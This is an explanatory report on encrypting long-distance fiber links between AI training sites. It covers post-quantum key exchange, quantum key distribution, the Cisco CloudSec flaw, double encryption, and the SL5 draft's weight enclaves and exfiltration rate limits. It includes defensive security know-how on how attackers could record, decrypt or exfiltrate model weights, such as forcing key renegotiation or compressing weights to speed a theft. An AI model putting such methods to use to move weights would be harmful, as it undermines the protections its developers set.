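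On an IPsec link, the attacker has to record the key exchange as well as the data. The first IKEv2 exchange is only a few kilobytes long and travels unencrypted. Later exchanges travel inside the encrypted session that the first one set up, so an attacker who missed the first one can't see the numbers needed to attack the rest. But the attacker can interrupt the fiber until the gateways drop the session and set up a new one, then record the new first exchange.

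The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether such recordings are a threat:

x + y > z

Here, x is how many years the data has to stay secret, y is how many years the operator needs to replace the vulnerable key exchange, and z is how many years pass before an attack works. Suppose model weights have to stay secret for three years, the upgrade takes one year, and an attack works in three years. Then x + y is 4, which is more than z, so the attacker will be able to read everything sent before the upgrade while it still needs to be secret.

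Estimating x for a training link takes judgment. Weights can lose their commercial value quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, would be worth little to a thief in 2026 because better models are free to download. Old weights can still be dangerous, since a model that can help attack computer networks keeps that ability. A thief could also search old weights for weaknesses that newer models share. Training methods stay valuable until competitors discover them independently. Training data that includes medical records or private messages can remain sensitive for decades.

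The NSA wants to protect some government secrets for even longer, 75 years or more, according to Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). Most AI companies can plan for a shorter period, but if a link carries training data as well as weights, the data may determine how long the encryption has to last.

### Why AES-256 is safer than the key exchange

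The best known quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among N possibilities in about √N steps. For AES-256, that is about 2¹²⁸ steps. Even a quantum computer that completed a step every nanosecond, which is far beyond any current design, would need about 10²² years. Adding machines helps less than in an ordinary search because M machines are only √M times as fast as one, so a trillion machines would still need about 10¹⁶ years.

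AES-128 has a smaller margin. The same hypothetical computer would need 585 years, and a million of them would need about seven months. Choosing AES-256 is therefore an easy precaution, but the operator also has to use a 256-bit long-term key. If a 128-bit MACsec key wraps a 256-bit session key, the attacker can attack the 128-bit key instead.

Shor's algorithm is a much greater threat to public-key cryptography. It can factor the large numbers used in RSA and solve the problems behind Diffie-Hellman, including the elliptic-curve version. The computation required grows only modestly with key length, so longer keys offer little protection. An attacker who recorded gᵃ and gᵇ could recover *a*, compute gᵃᵇ and derive the session keys.

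Forging a certificate's signature in 2035 wouldn't decrypt traffic recorded in 2026, but it would let an attacker impersonate a router from then on. An operator with limited time should therefore replace the key exchange before the certificates.

### What pre-shared MACsec keys protect

MACsec with a random pre-shared key uses no public-key cryptography on the link. Key agreement relies only on AES and the key both routers already hold, so neither Shor's algorithm nor a new attack on elliptic curves would help someone decrypt recorded traffic.

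That protection depends on how the operator created and delivered the key. If an administrator typed in a memorable phrase, an attacker could record one key agreement message and test guesses at the phrase against the message's integrity tag on an ordinary computer. If a central controller sent the key to the routers over a connection protected by elliptic-curve cryptography, an attacker who recorded that connection might recover the key later. To avoid this, the operator can carry the keys to each site or send them over a connection that uses post-quantum cryptography.

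The drawback is the loss of forward secrecy. An attacker who stole a long-term key that had been in place for a year could decrypt any of that year's traffic they had recorded. An 800-gigabit port running at full speed sends about 3.2 exabytes a year in each direction.

Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a stolen key, as long as the operator deletes every copy of the old keys, including backups. The operator could also compute each day's key from the previous day's with a one-way function, then delete the old key. A thief who stole one key could not compute earlier keys but could compute later ones, so the operator would still need to introduce fresh random keys from time to time.

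### Mixing a secret into IKEv2

IPsec gateways can add a pre-shared key without giving up Diffie-Hellman. RFC 8784, an internet standard from 2020, describes how. IKEv2 normally derives all its IPsec session keys from a value called SK_d, which comes from the Diffie-Hellman secret. Under RFC 8784, the gateways first compute that value as usual, here written SK_d′, and then mix in the pre-shared key (PPK):

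SK_d = prf+(PPK, SK_d′)

The function prf+ produces new key material that looks random to anyone who lacks either input. An attacker therefore needs both the PPK and a way to break the recorded Diffie-Hellman exchange. Stealing the PPK alone does not expose past traffic, which is an advantage over pre-shared MACsec keys.

The change does not cover the keys that encrypt the first IKEv2 session. An attacker with a quantum computer could read the gateways' identities and settings in that session, but not the traffic in the tunnel. The standard also lets gateways connect without a PPK during an upgrade, so the operator should require a PPK once both gateways have one.

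### How ML-KEM works

ML-KEM lets two ends create a shared secret without installing one beforehand. NIST published it as a standard in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small random errors. A version with single numbers shows the idea, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 3,329:

1. Atlanta chooses a secret s = 2 and an error of 1. It publishes a = 1,000 and t = 1,000 × 2 + 1 = 2,001.
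2. Wisconsin wants to send the bit 1, which it represents as 1,665, about half of 3,329. A 0 bit would be 0. It chooses a secret r = 3 and the errors −1 and 2.
3. Wisconsin sends u = 1,000 × 3 − 1 = 2,999 and v = 2,001 × 3 + 2 + 1,665 = 7,670, which wraps around to 1,012.
4. Atlanta computes v − s × u = 1,012 − 5,998, which wraps around to 1,672. This is close to 1,665, so the bit is 1.

The errors left a difference of only 7, too small to change the answer. With single numbers, an eavesdropper could try every s. The common version, ML-KEM-768, has 768 secret numbers, and no known algorithm can find them in a practical time, even on a quantum computer. The two ends use the method to agree on 256 random bits and derive a key from them.

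RFC 9370 (2023) lets IKEv2 gateways run up to seven more key exchanges after the first. A gateway can start with an elliptic-curve exchange and add ML-KEM. After each exchange, both ends mix the new secret into the existing key material, so an attacker who recorded all the traffic has to break every exchange. This combination, called a hybrid, also protects against an undiscovered flaw in ML-KEM, which has had fewer years of public scrutiny than elliptic curves.

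The added exchange has almost no effect on a training run. The largest version, ML-KEM-1024, sends 1,568 bytes in each direction, compared with 32 for a common elliptic-curve exchange. That is slightly too long for an ordinary 1,500-byte packet, but the extra exchanges can split their messages across packets. Each extra exchange adds a round trip, which takes about 11 milliseconds between Atlanta and Wisconsin. Traffic keeps flowing during a key replacement because the gateways use the old key until the new one is ready, and the AES circuits don't change.

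Google's PSP relies on a separate secure connection to deliver its keys, so that connection needs post-quantum protection too. Google Cloud says its internal system ALTS already supports ML-KEM. A MACsec port that uses certificate logins also needs a post-quantum exchange in its TLS login, because the long-term key comes from that login.

### The disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators and suppliers of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, explained that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

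Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They did not say whether those include the links between training sites.

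The announcement of these weaknesses was easy to confuse with a separate result that Anthropic had just published about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM. The companies' joint statement says the two are unrelated. Bellovin describes the lattice result as academically interesting but of little immediate use to anyone without a quantum computer larger than the universe. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also said the result did not threaten post-quantum cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings had rattled markets. On December 6, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) concluded from the joint statement that a collapse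 of cryptography was not imminent.

### Are 256-bit elliptic curves broken?

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thinks most elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points to the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. It includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies reported no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

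A mathematical attack could plausibly break small curves but not larger ones. The best public attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations against a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² against P-384. If a new method reduced both exponents by a third, the smaller curve would need about 2⁸⁵ operations, while P-384 would still need 2¹²⁸. The one-third reduction is only an illustration, because nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed knows the real reductions.

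Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced because the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. A new advisory would probably make the same choices with or without an attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. Their objection also weakens Bellovin's inference that AI has made no progress on factoring, since the NSA may still accept RSA simply because it accepted RSA before.

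The companies later said that the post-quantum standards use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. That would be true whether the problem was in elliptic curves, RSA or both, so the statement doesn't settle the disagreement.

For link encryption, the consequences depend mainly on how each end gets its keys:

| Link | Source of the key | At risk from a future quantum computer? | At risk if 256-bit curves are weak? |
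|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec with a random pre-shared key | The operator installs it | No, if delivery was also safe | No, if delivery was also safe |
| MACsec with certificate logins | TLS exchange | Yes, without ML-KEM or similar | Yes, if the login relies on them |
| IPsec | IKEv2 exchange | Yes, without a PPK, ML-KEM or similar | Yes, if the exchange relies on them |
| PSP | A separate secure connection | Depends on that connection | Depends on that connection |
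| Optical encryption | The vendor's own method | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |

None of the public statements reports a weakness in AES. The NSA's list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, but not the ciphers that encrypt traffic. Operators therefore have no reason to replace their AES hardware. Those using P-256 or Curve25519 alone should not wait for the details, because upgrading later won't protect traffic that an attacker records today. Hurst and Valsorda disagree about the curves, but both recommend switching to hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM now.

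### Deadlines and equipment

The US government had set a timetable before the December announcements. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on June 22, 2026. The order cites the risk that adversaries will collect data now and decrypt it later. Federal agencies must move their most valuable systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. That article gives the order a different number, so anyone who has to comply would be safer taking the dates from the order itself.

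National security systems follow the NSA's stricter rules, called CNSA 2.0, which require the strongest version of ML-KEM. The rules begin to apply to new purchases on January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's NCSC kept its target of January 1, 2031, for the most important migrations after the NSA's announcement.

These deadlines do not directly cover an AI company's own training links. A company that adopted the federal date anyway would give attackers four more years to record traffic they might later read. It could move much sooner, because it controls both ends of the link and doesn't have to wait for customers to update their software.

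Old hardware may be the main obstacle. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Hurst suggests asking vendors how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify its firmware (built-in software). If the only way is to replace the circuit board, an attacker who learns to forge signatures could install malicious firmware on a router or transponder, even if its traffic encryption is still sound.

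Adding a post-quantum certificate authority does not protect a router that still trusts the old one, because an attacker can forge a certificate from the old authority. The operator also has to remove the old authority from every router.

### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates shared keys by sending very faint light through a fiber. Its secrecy comes from the physics of measurement, so it doesn't depend on a mathematical problem remaining hard. In the best-known version:

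1. The sender encodes random bits in pulses that ideally contain one photon (a single particle of light) each. For each bit, it picks one of two encodings at random.
2. The receiver measures each photon, also choosing between the encodings at random. A wrong choice gives a random result.
3. The two ends announce their choices over an ordinary connection, without revealing the bits, and keep the bits for which the choices matched.
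4. They compare a sample of those bits. An eavesdropper who measured and resent every photon would have made about a quarter of them wrong.
5. If there are few errors, they correct them and compress the remaining bits into a shorter key that an eavesdropper knows almost nothing about.

JPMorgan Chase, Toshiba and Ciena tested QKD in 2022 on a fiber that also carried two 800-gigabit channels and eight 100-gigabit channels. Across 70 kilometers, QKD produced 66.16 kilobits of key per second, enough to give 258 channels a new 256-bit key every second. JPMorgan Chase later used QKD keys in an IPsec test in Singapore, across 46 kilometers of installed fiber.

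These rates are more than enough to supply AES keys, but AES still encrypts the data. To avoid relying on AES, the two ends would need one secret key bit for every bit of data. At 66.16 kilobits per second, sending the 2-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model that way would take more than seven years.

Distance is a harder problem because an ordinary amplifier cannot copy a photon's quantum state without disturbing it. Good fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, so only about one photon in 10²² would survive the 1,100 kilometers between Atlanta and Wisconsin. A source sending a billion photons per second would get one through roughly every 300,000 years. More advanced methods have reached about 1,000 kilometers in laboratories, but at far less than one bit of key per second.

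Long QKD networks therefore use trusted relays. A relay shares key k₁ with one neighbor and k₂ with the other, and announces k₁ ⊕ k₂. The second neighbor combines this with k₂ to recover k₁, so both neighbors share k₁, but the relay also has it. With 70-kilometer sections, the route from Atlanta to Wisconsin would need 15 relays, and an attacker who broke into one could learn every key that passed through it. Ordinary MACsec or optical encryption can protect traffic on the same route without placing keys in any amplifier hut.

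The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution (QKD) for national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. Its objections include the need for special equipment, the cost and insider risk of relays, the difficulty of verifying real devices, and the ease of blocking the signal. QKD also doesn't authenticate who is at the other end, so it still needs a pre-shared key or digital signatures. Britain's NCSC does not endorse QKD for government or military use. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies concluded in 2024 that it suited only niche uses and that post-quantum cryptography should come first.

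The physicists Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf answered the NSA in 2023, arguing that some of its objections to QKD were unjustified and that better technology should resolve others. Quantum repeaters, for example, could extend QKD without trusted relays, but they are still experimental. Supporters of QKD also point out that authentication only has to hold during the exchange, so old keys stay secret even if someone breaks the signature method ten years later. The December disclosures strengthen their case against relying on mathematical problems alone, since those weaknesses had gone unnoticed in cryptography already in use.

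Pre-shared keys are as independent of public-key mathematics as QKD and cost much less. A 1-terabyte disk holds 31 billion random 256-bit keys, enough to give each of 13 ports a new key every second for 76 years. But a thief who copied the disk could read future traffic, whereas QKD creates keys only when the link needs them. An operator with two guarded sites less than 100 kilometers apart might find QKD worth paying for. It could feed the QKD keys into IKEv2 through RFC 8784 and also run ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

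## Is encryption enough for links that carry frontier model weights?

On July 5, 2023, Cisco warned of a flaw in CloudSec, a feature of its Nexus 9000 switches that encrypted traffic between data center sites. CloudSec worked much like MACsec but could cross routed networks. Without a password, an attacker on the path between two sites could intercept the traffic, break the encryption by analyzing the ciphertext, and read or alter the data.

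Cisco traced the flaw (CVE-2023-20185) to the way its switches implemented the ciphers, so the ciphers themselves may have been sound. It gave no further detail, and nonce reuse is one of several mistakes that would have these effects.

Cisco had no software fix or workaround, so it told customers to turn CloudSec off and contact their support organization. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2023) repeated the warning and listed the affected models in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Cisco Nexus 9000 Series Fabric Switches*. Cisco never repaired the feature. According to its advisory, last updated in April 2026, newer software no longer includes CloudSec, and nothing else on the current switches of this type fully encrypts traffic between sites. Cisco suggests encrypting the underlying connections instead.

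Cisco's testers found the flaw, and the company knows of no attack that used it. That is only mildly reassuring, because someone who recorded the traffic would have left no evidence for Cisco to find. Turning CloudSec off also did not protect data an attacker had already recorded.

Some flaws may be deliberate. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its NetScreen firewalls that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Outside researchers found that someone had changed a constant in the firewalls' random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, mentions allegations that the NSA had put a backdoor in that generator. It also describes a backdoor that cut the key to 32 bits in an export version of TETRA, a police radio standard. That backdoor existed from 1995 but became public only in 2023.

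### Two encryptors in series

A second, independent layer of encryption would have kept CloudSec traffic secret despite the flaw. The NSA calls this approach the "Rule of Two". The rule comes from a program that lets US agencies protect classified information with commercial products if they use two layers.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from RAND's 2024 report for protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public research. Its publisher, the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, lists security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

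The draft requires at least two inline network encryptors from different suppliers on every connection between facilities. On a link from Atlanta to Wisconsin, a packet would take this path:

1. The router in Atlanta sends the packet to encryptor A.
2. Encryptor A encrypts it and passes the result to encryptor B, which encrypts it again with a different key.
3. The packet crosses the fiber.
4. In Wisconsin, a second encryptor B removes the outer layer and a second encryptor A removes the inner one.

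A flaw in either product alone therefore leaves the traffic hidden from anyone tapping the fiber.

The benefit of a second layer of encryption depends on how independent the two products are. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 1 in 10,000. If 0.2 percentage points of that 1 percent come from a part that both products share, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 500, and the second layer reduces the risk fivefold instead of a hundredfold.

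Thiergart and colleagues count suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors. Two brands could meet this definition and still use the same cipher circuit, since companies such as Rambus license their designs to many chipmakers. A buyer should ask who designed the cipher circuits, the random number generator and the key agreement software. The layers also need separate keys and, ideally, separate administrators, because one stolen password could otherwise open both.

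Using a different key agreement method for each layer adds further protection. One layer could use random pre-shared keys and the other a hybrid exchange with ML-KEM, so a new attack on elliptic curves would not expose the traffic. Both layers would probably still use AES, so a break of AES would defeat both.

### What FIPS 140-3 tests

The draft requires the encryptors' cryptographic modules to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. A module is the part of a product that performs the cryptography, which may be a chip, a circuit board or the whole device. An accredited laboratory examines the module, and a joint US and Canadian program reviews the results and issues the certificate.

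The laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms and gives the right answers for known inputs. It also examines how the module creates and erases keys, who can operate it and whether it tests itself at startup. Higher levels require more physical protection. At Level 2, opening the module should leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the module must also detect when a cover is opened and erase its unprotected keys, and it must identify each operator individually. Physical protection matters for equipment in a remote building, where a thief might have an hour alone with it.

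A validated module can compute AES correctly in every test and still have an exploitable bug in the software around it. A certificate covers only particular versions, so an operator who installs an urgent security update may then be running an unvalidated version. The tests don't measure whether the device keeps up with an 800-gigabit port, and they can't show whether the operator will configure it properly.

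Government agencies and their contractors can also buy Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA has certified for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 a higher standard and suggest it may be preferable if a company can get government help. They leave open whether FIPS Level 3 is enough against the attackers they describe.

### How many encryptors does a link need?

A 10-terabit link needs 13 encryptors of 800 gigabits per second for each layer at each end. Two layers at two ends bring the total to 52. Slower devices quickly multiply the number:

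| Speed of each encryptor | Per layer at each end | One layer, both ends | Two layers, both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Gbit/s | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 Gbit/s | 100 | 200 | 400 |

WhiteFiber's 136-terabit link would need 680 of the fastest devices. In Epoch AI's hypothetical run, each link between neighboring sites would need 30,000, so the 22 links between the 23 sites would need 660,000.

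It may be hard to find a product that is both fast enough and certified to the level the draft requires, FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Ciena's 1.6-terabit transponder is fast enough, but the company lists it at Level 2, and the draft asks for inline encryptors at the facility boundary, not transponders. Thales has sold dedicated encryptors for 100-gigabit links, but their Level 3 certificates are under the older FIPS 140-2, which would not satisfy the draft either. A buyer should check NIST's public list of validated modules before assuming the 52-device design is possible.

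More devices also mean more failures. If 2 percent of encryptors fail each year, a link with 52 of them will have about one failure a year. Each path passes through four encryptors, and if any one fails, the link loses a thirteenth of its capacity. One spare path would require four more devices. Under the draft, encryptors should block traffic when they fail, but the design of suitable backups is an open question.

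Encrypting the link twice would slow training only slightly. In the earlier example of a 2-terabyte exchange, an inner layer of IPsec and an outer layer of MACsec would together add 86 bytes to each frame and 33 milliseconds to the 1.6-second exchange. If the accelerators compute for 10 seconds between exchanges, each cycle takes about 0.3 percent longer, which is equivalent to losing 288 accelerators out of 100,000.

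Cloud operators usually use simpler protection. Microsoft and Oracle say they use MACsec between their data centers, while AWS adds a second layer to some customer traffic. An operator that wants two layers without buying 52 separate boxes could turn on MACsec in its routers and use encrypting transponders from a different vendor. This would not meet the SL5 draft's requirements, but it would protect against a flaw like CloudSec's in either product.

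### Why the draft keeps weights off the link

Under the draft, a link between facilities cannot be used for training, even if it is encrypted twice. Thiergart and colleagues divide a company's protected systems into two parts. The broader SL5 network has no connection to the internet but can span several cities over doubly encrypted links. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including the training systems. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and enclaves in different facilities cannot have a direct network connection to each other.

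This separation deals with a problem that encryption cannot solve. An attacker who controls a server inside the enclave doesn't need to break the encryptors, because they will encrypt stolen weights as reliably as legitimate traffic. The weights could then travel to a less protected site. The draft therefore calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the enclave. A simple way to set the limit is:

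maximum rate = size of the weights ÷ time a theft should take

For the theft of 2 terabytes of weights to take a year, the transfer rate must be limited to about 0.5 megabits per second. An attacker could shorten the theft by compressing the model first. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the year to three months, so the company should base its calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

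Half a megabit per second is enough for roughly 10,000 words of text every second. The draft suggests ways to use less, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. The limit is far too low for gradients, because a full gradient is as large as the model and one exchange would take a year. Even if the sites exchanged 2 terabytes only every 1,000 seconds, as a DiLoCo-style run might, they would need an average of 16 gigabits per second, over 30,000 times the limit.

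Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. Training across sites does not meet that condition, because a limit high enough to let the gradient out would also let the model out.

The draft also requires a protected distribution system for enclave traffic that leaves the most secure area, even when that traffic is encrypted. Such a system is a cable route built to prevent or reveal physical access. A company could build one between neighboring buildings, but guarding 1,100 kilometers of fiber to the same standard is hardly realistic.

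### Can long links be secured against states at all?

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether even several validated encryptors in series can protect a long-distance connection against a state, and they ask for evidence that might change the requirement.

The NSA allows classified information to travel over networks the government does not control if two layers of commercial encryption protect it. A company could reasonably argue that the same protection is enough for model weights. With two layers, an attacker would also have to find two usable flaws and keep exploits for both working through software updates.

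But a brief breach of the training link is unusually valuable to an attacker, because a complete copy of the weights can cross it in 1.6 seconds. An attacker with a billion-dollar budget could afford to study both products, bribe employees at both suppliers or tamper with devices before delivery. The attacker could also record the traffic now and wait for the second flaw to appear. Packet sizes and timing may also remain visible.

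The number of sites matters as much as the strength of the encryption, because an attacker needs to break into only one site when every site holds a full copy of the model. If each site has a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in each year and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in a year is about 4 percent with two sites and 37 percent with 23.

The draft addresses part of this risk by keeping data encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator, so the surrounding server could not read it. Today's chips do not fully meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on protections in the server's main processor and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

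### Carrying gradients on disks

Under the draft, transfers that exceed an enclave's limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Disks have enough capacity for this, since a single one can hold a 2-terabyte update. Sending one such update a day in each direction matches a 185-megabit-per-second network link.

The problem is delay. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site completes 8,640 steps between daily exchanges, compared with 100 in the earlier DiLoCo example. A 700-mile drive takes about 12 hours, so accelerators that wait for the disk sit idle for half of each day. If they continue training instead, the update is more than 4,300 steps old when it arrives, and the two copies of the model have drifted further apart.

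Reinforcement learning might tolerate daily exchanges better. In this phase, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts can take much longer than calculating the update. If one round takes ten minutes, a site completes 144 rounds a day, so a daily exchange departs less from normal practice. Thiergart and colleagues present daily exchanges for reinforcement learning as a speculative, untested example.

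A disk also creates security problems. One large enough for the gradient can also hold the weights, so someone has to check its contents before the enclave encrypts them. The receiving site has to guard against malicious files. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices over 15 years to reach isolated networks. ESET suspected state involvement in all of them, and almost half used a software flaw to run automatically when someone inserted the device.

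Physical transport still has advantages over a permanent link. An attacker cannot send packets through a disk, and a missing disk is easier to notice than a tap on a remote fiber. A company could also send the key separately and require two people to accompany each disk.

### What government and RAND guidance recommends

NIST recognizes the threat but has not yet proposed a specific response. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST opened for public comment in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) identify training across several data centers as a separate threat. They use Microsoft's AI WAN as an example and warn that attackers could intercept traffic or insert themselves between sites.

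None of the solutions Guo and Tomlinson list is designed for these links. They recommend checking every user and device continually, using hardware that verifies its own software, and processing data in protected areas of a chip. Those measures could reduce the damage from a compromised router or server, but they do not determine how many encryption layers an operator should use or where those layers should end. Guo and Tomlinson also mention that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing traffic, but do not discuss how this would affect gradient exchanges. They acknowledge that AI data centers still lack established security standards.

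Designs connected with RAND go further toward isolation. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a security consultant, started with the losses a data center must prevent and removed unnecessary features until they had a design that could resist attack by a state. Their choices included fixed software, few people on site and no networking. Work would arrive intermittently, and users would have to tolerate delays.

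RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that would run trained models behind data diodes, which physically allow data to pass in only one direction. RAND thinks the design can be built with existing technology, but says its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is much less suited to training across sites, because every site must continually send and receive large updates.

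Isolation can fail too. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks found unintended communication about 300 times a year. A company that moved all its training to one campus would still have to look for forgotten connections, unauthorized devices and extra copies of the weights.

### Matching the protection to the threat

One well-configured layer of AES-256 should make the fiber an unattractive target for an attacker with the resources of an ordinary criminal group, because stealing a password or finding a badly protected copy of the weights would probably be easier. RAND counts more than 20,000 reported data breaches in the United States, and in over 11 percent of them an organization unintentionally disclosed its own information.

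Companies training frontier models have reason to plan for stronger opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* concludes that the data centers now under construction are not on track to resist advanced state attacks. Both publishers are policy organizations that argue for more security, and neither report measures how often states attack fiber links.

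Double encryption is easy to justify at this level. Even with 52 devices, it is likely to cost little compared with two sites full of accelerators, and it slows training by a fraction of a percent. It also protects against a documented kind of failure. The operator still has to limit who can reach the routers, servers and keys at both ends.

Keeping the weights at one site is far more restrictive because it limits the size of the training run. Even at the size Epoch AI projects for 2028, Microsoft's Wisconsin site would draw less than a quarter of the power that the hypothetical 10-gigawatt run needs. A company that followed the SL5 draft would have to train a smaller model, take longer or find much more power in one place. It could fall behind competitors that kept training across several sites.

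That sacrifice may be reasonable for some models and excessive for others. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for companies close to automating AI research, where a stolen model could help a rival state build better ones. A model has little need for an enclave if an equally capable one is already free to download. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues take a similar view of training methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They warn that protection against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, government support and years of preparation, and they leave each organization to decide which discoveries justify that effort.

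Waiting to decide limits what a company can do later. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach its standard within six months of choosing to do so. A company could perhaps install a second layer of encryptors in that time if suitable products were available. But six months is too short to bring a training run that depends on two distant sites together at one site, because a large new grid connection takes years.
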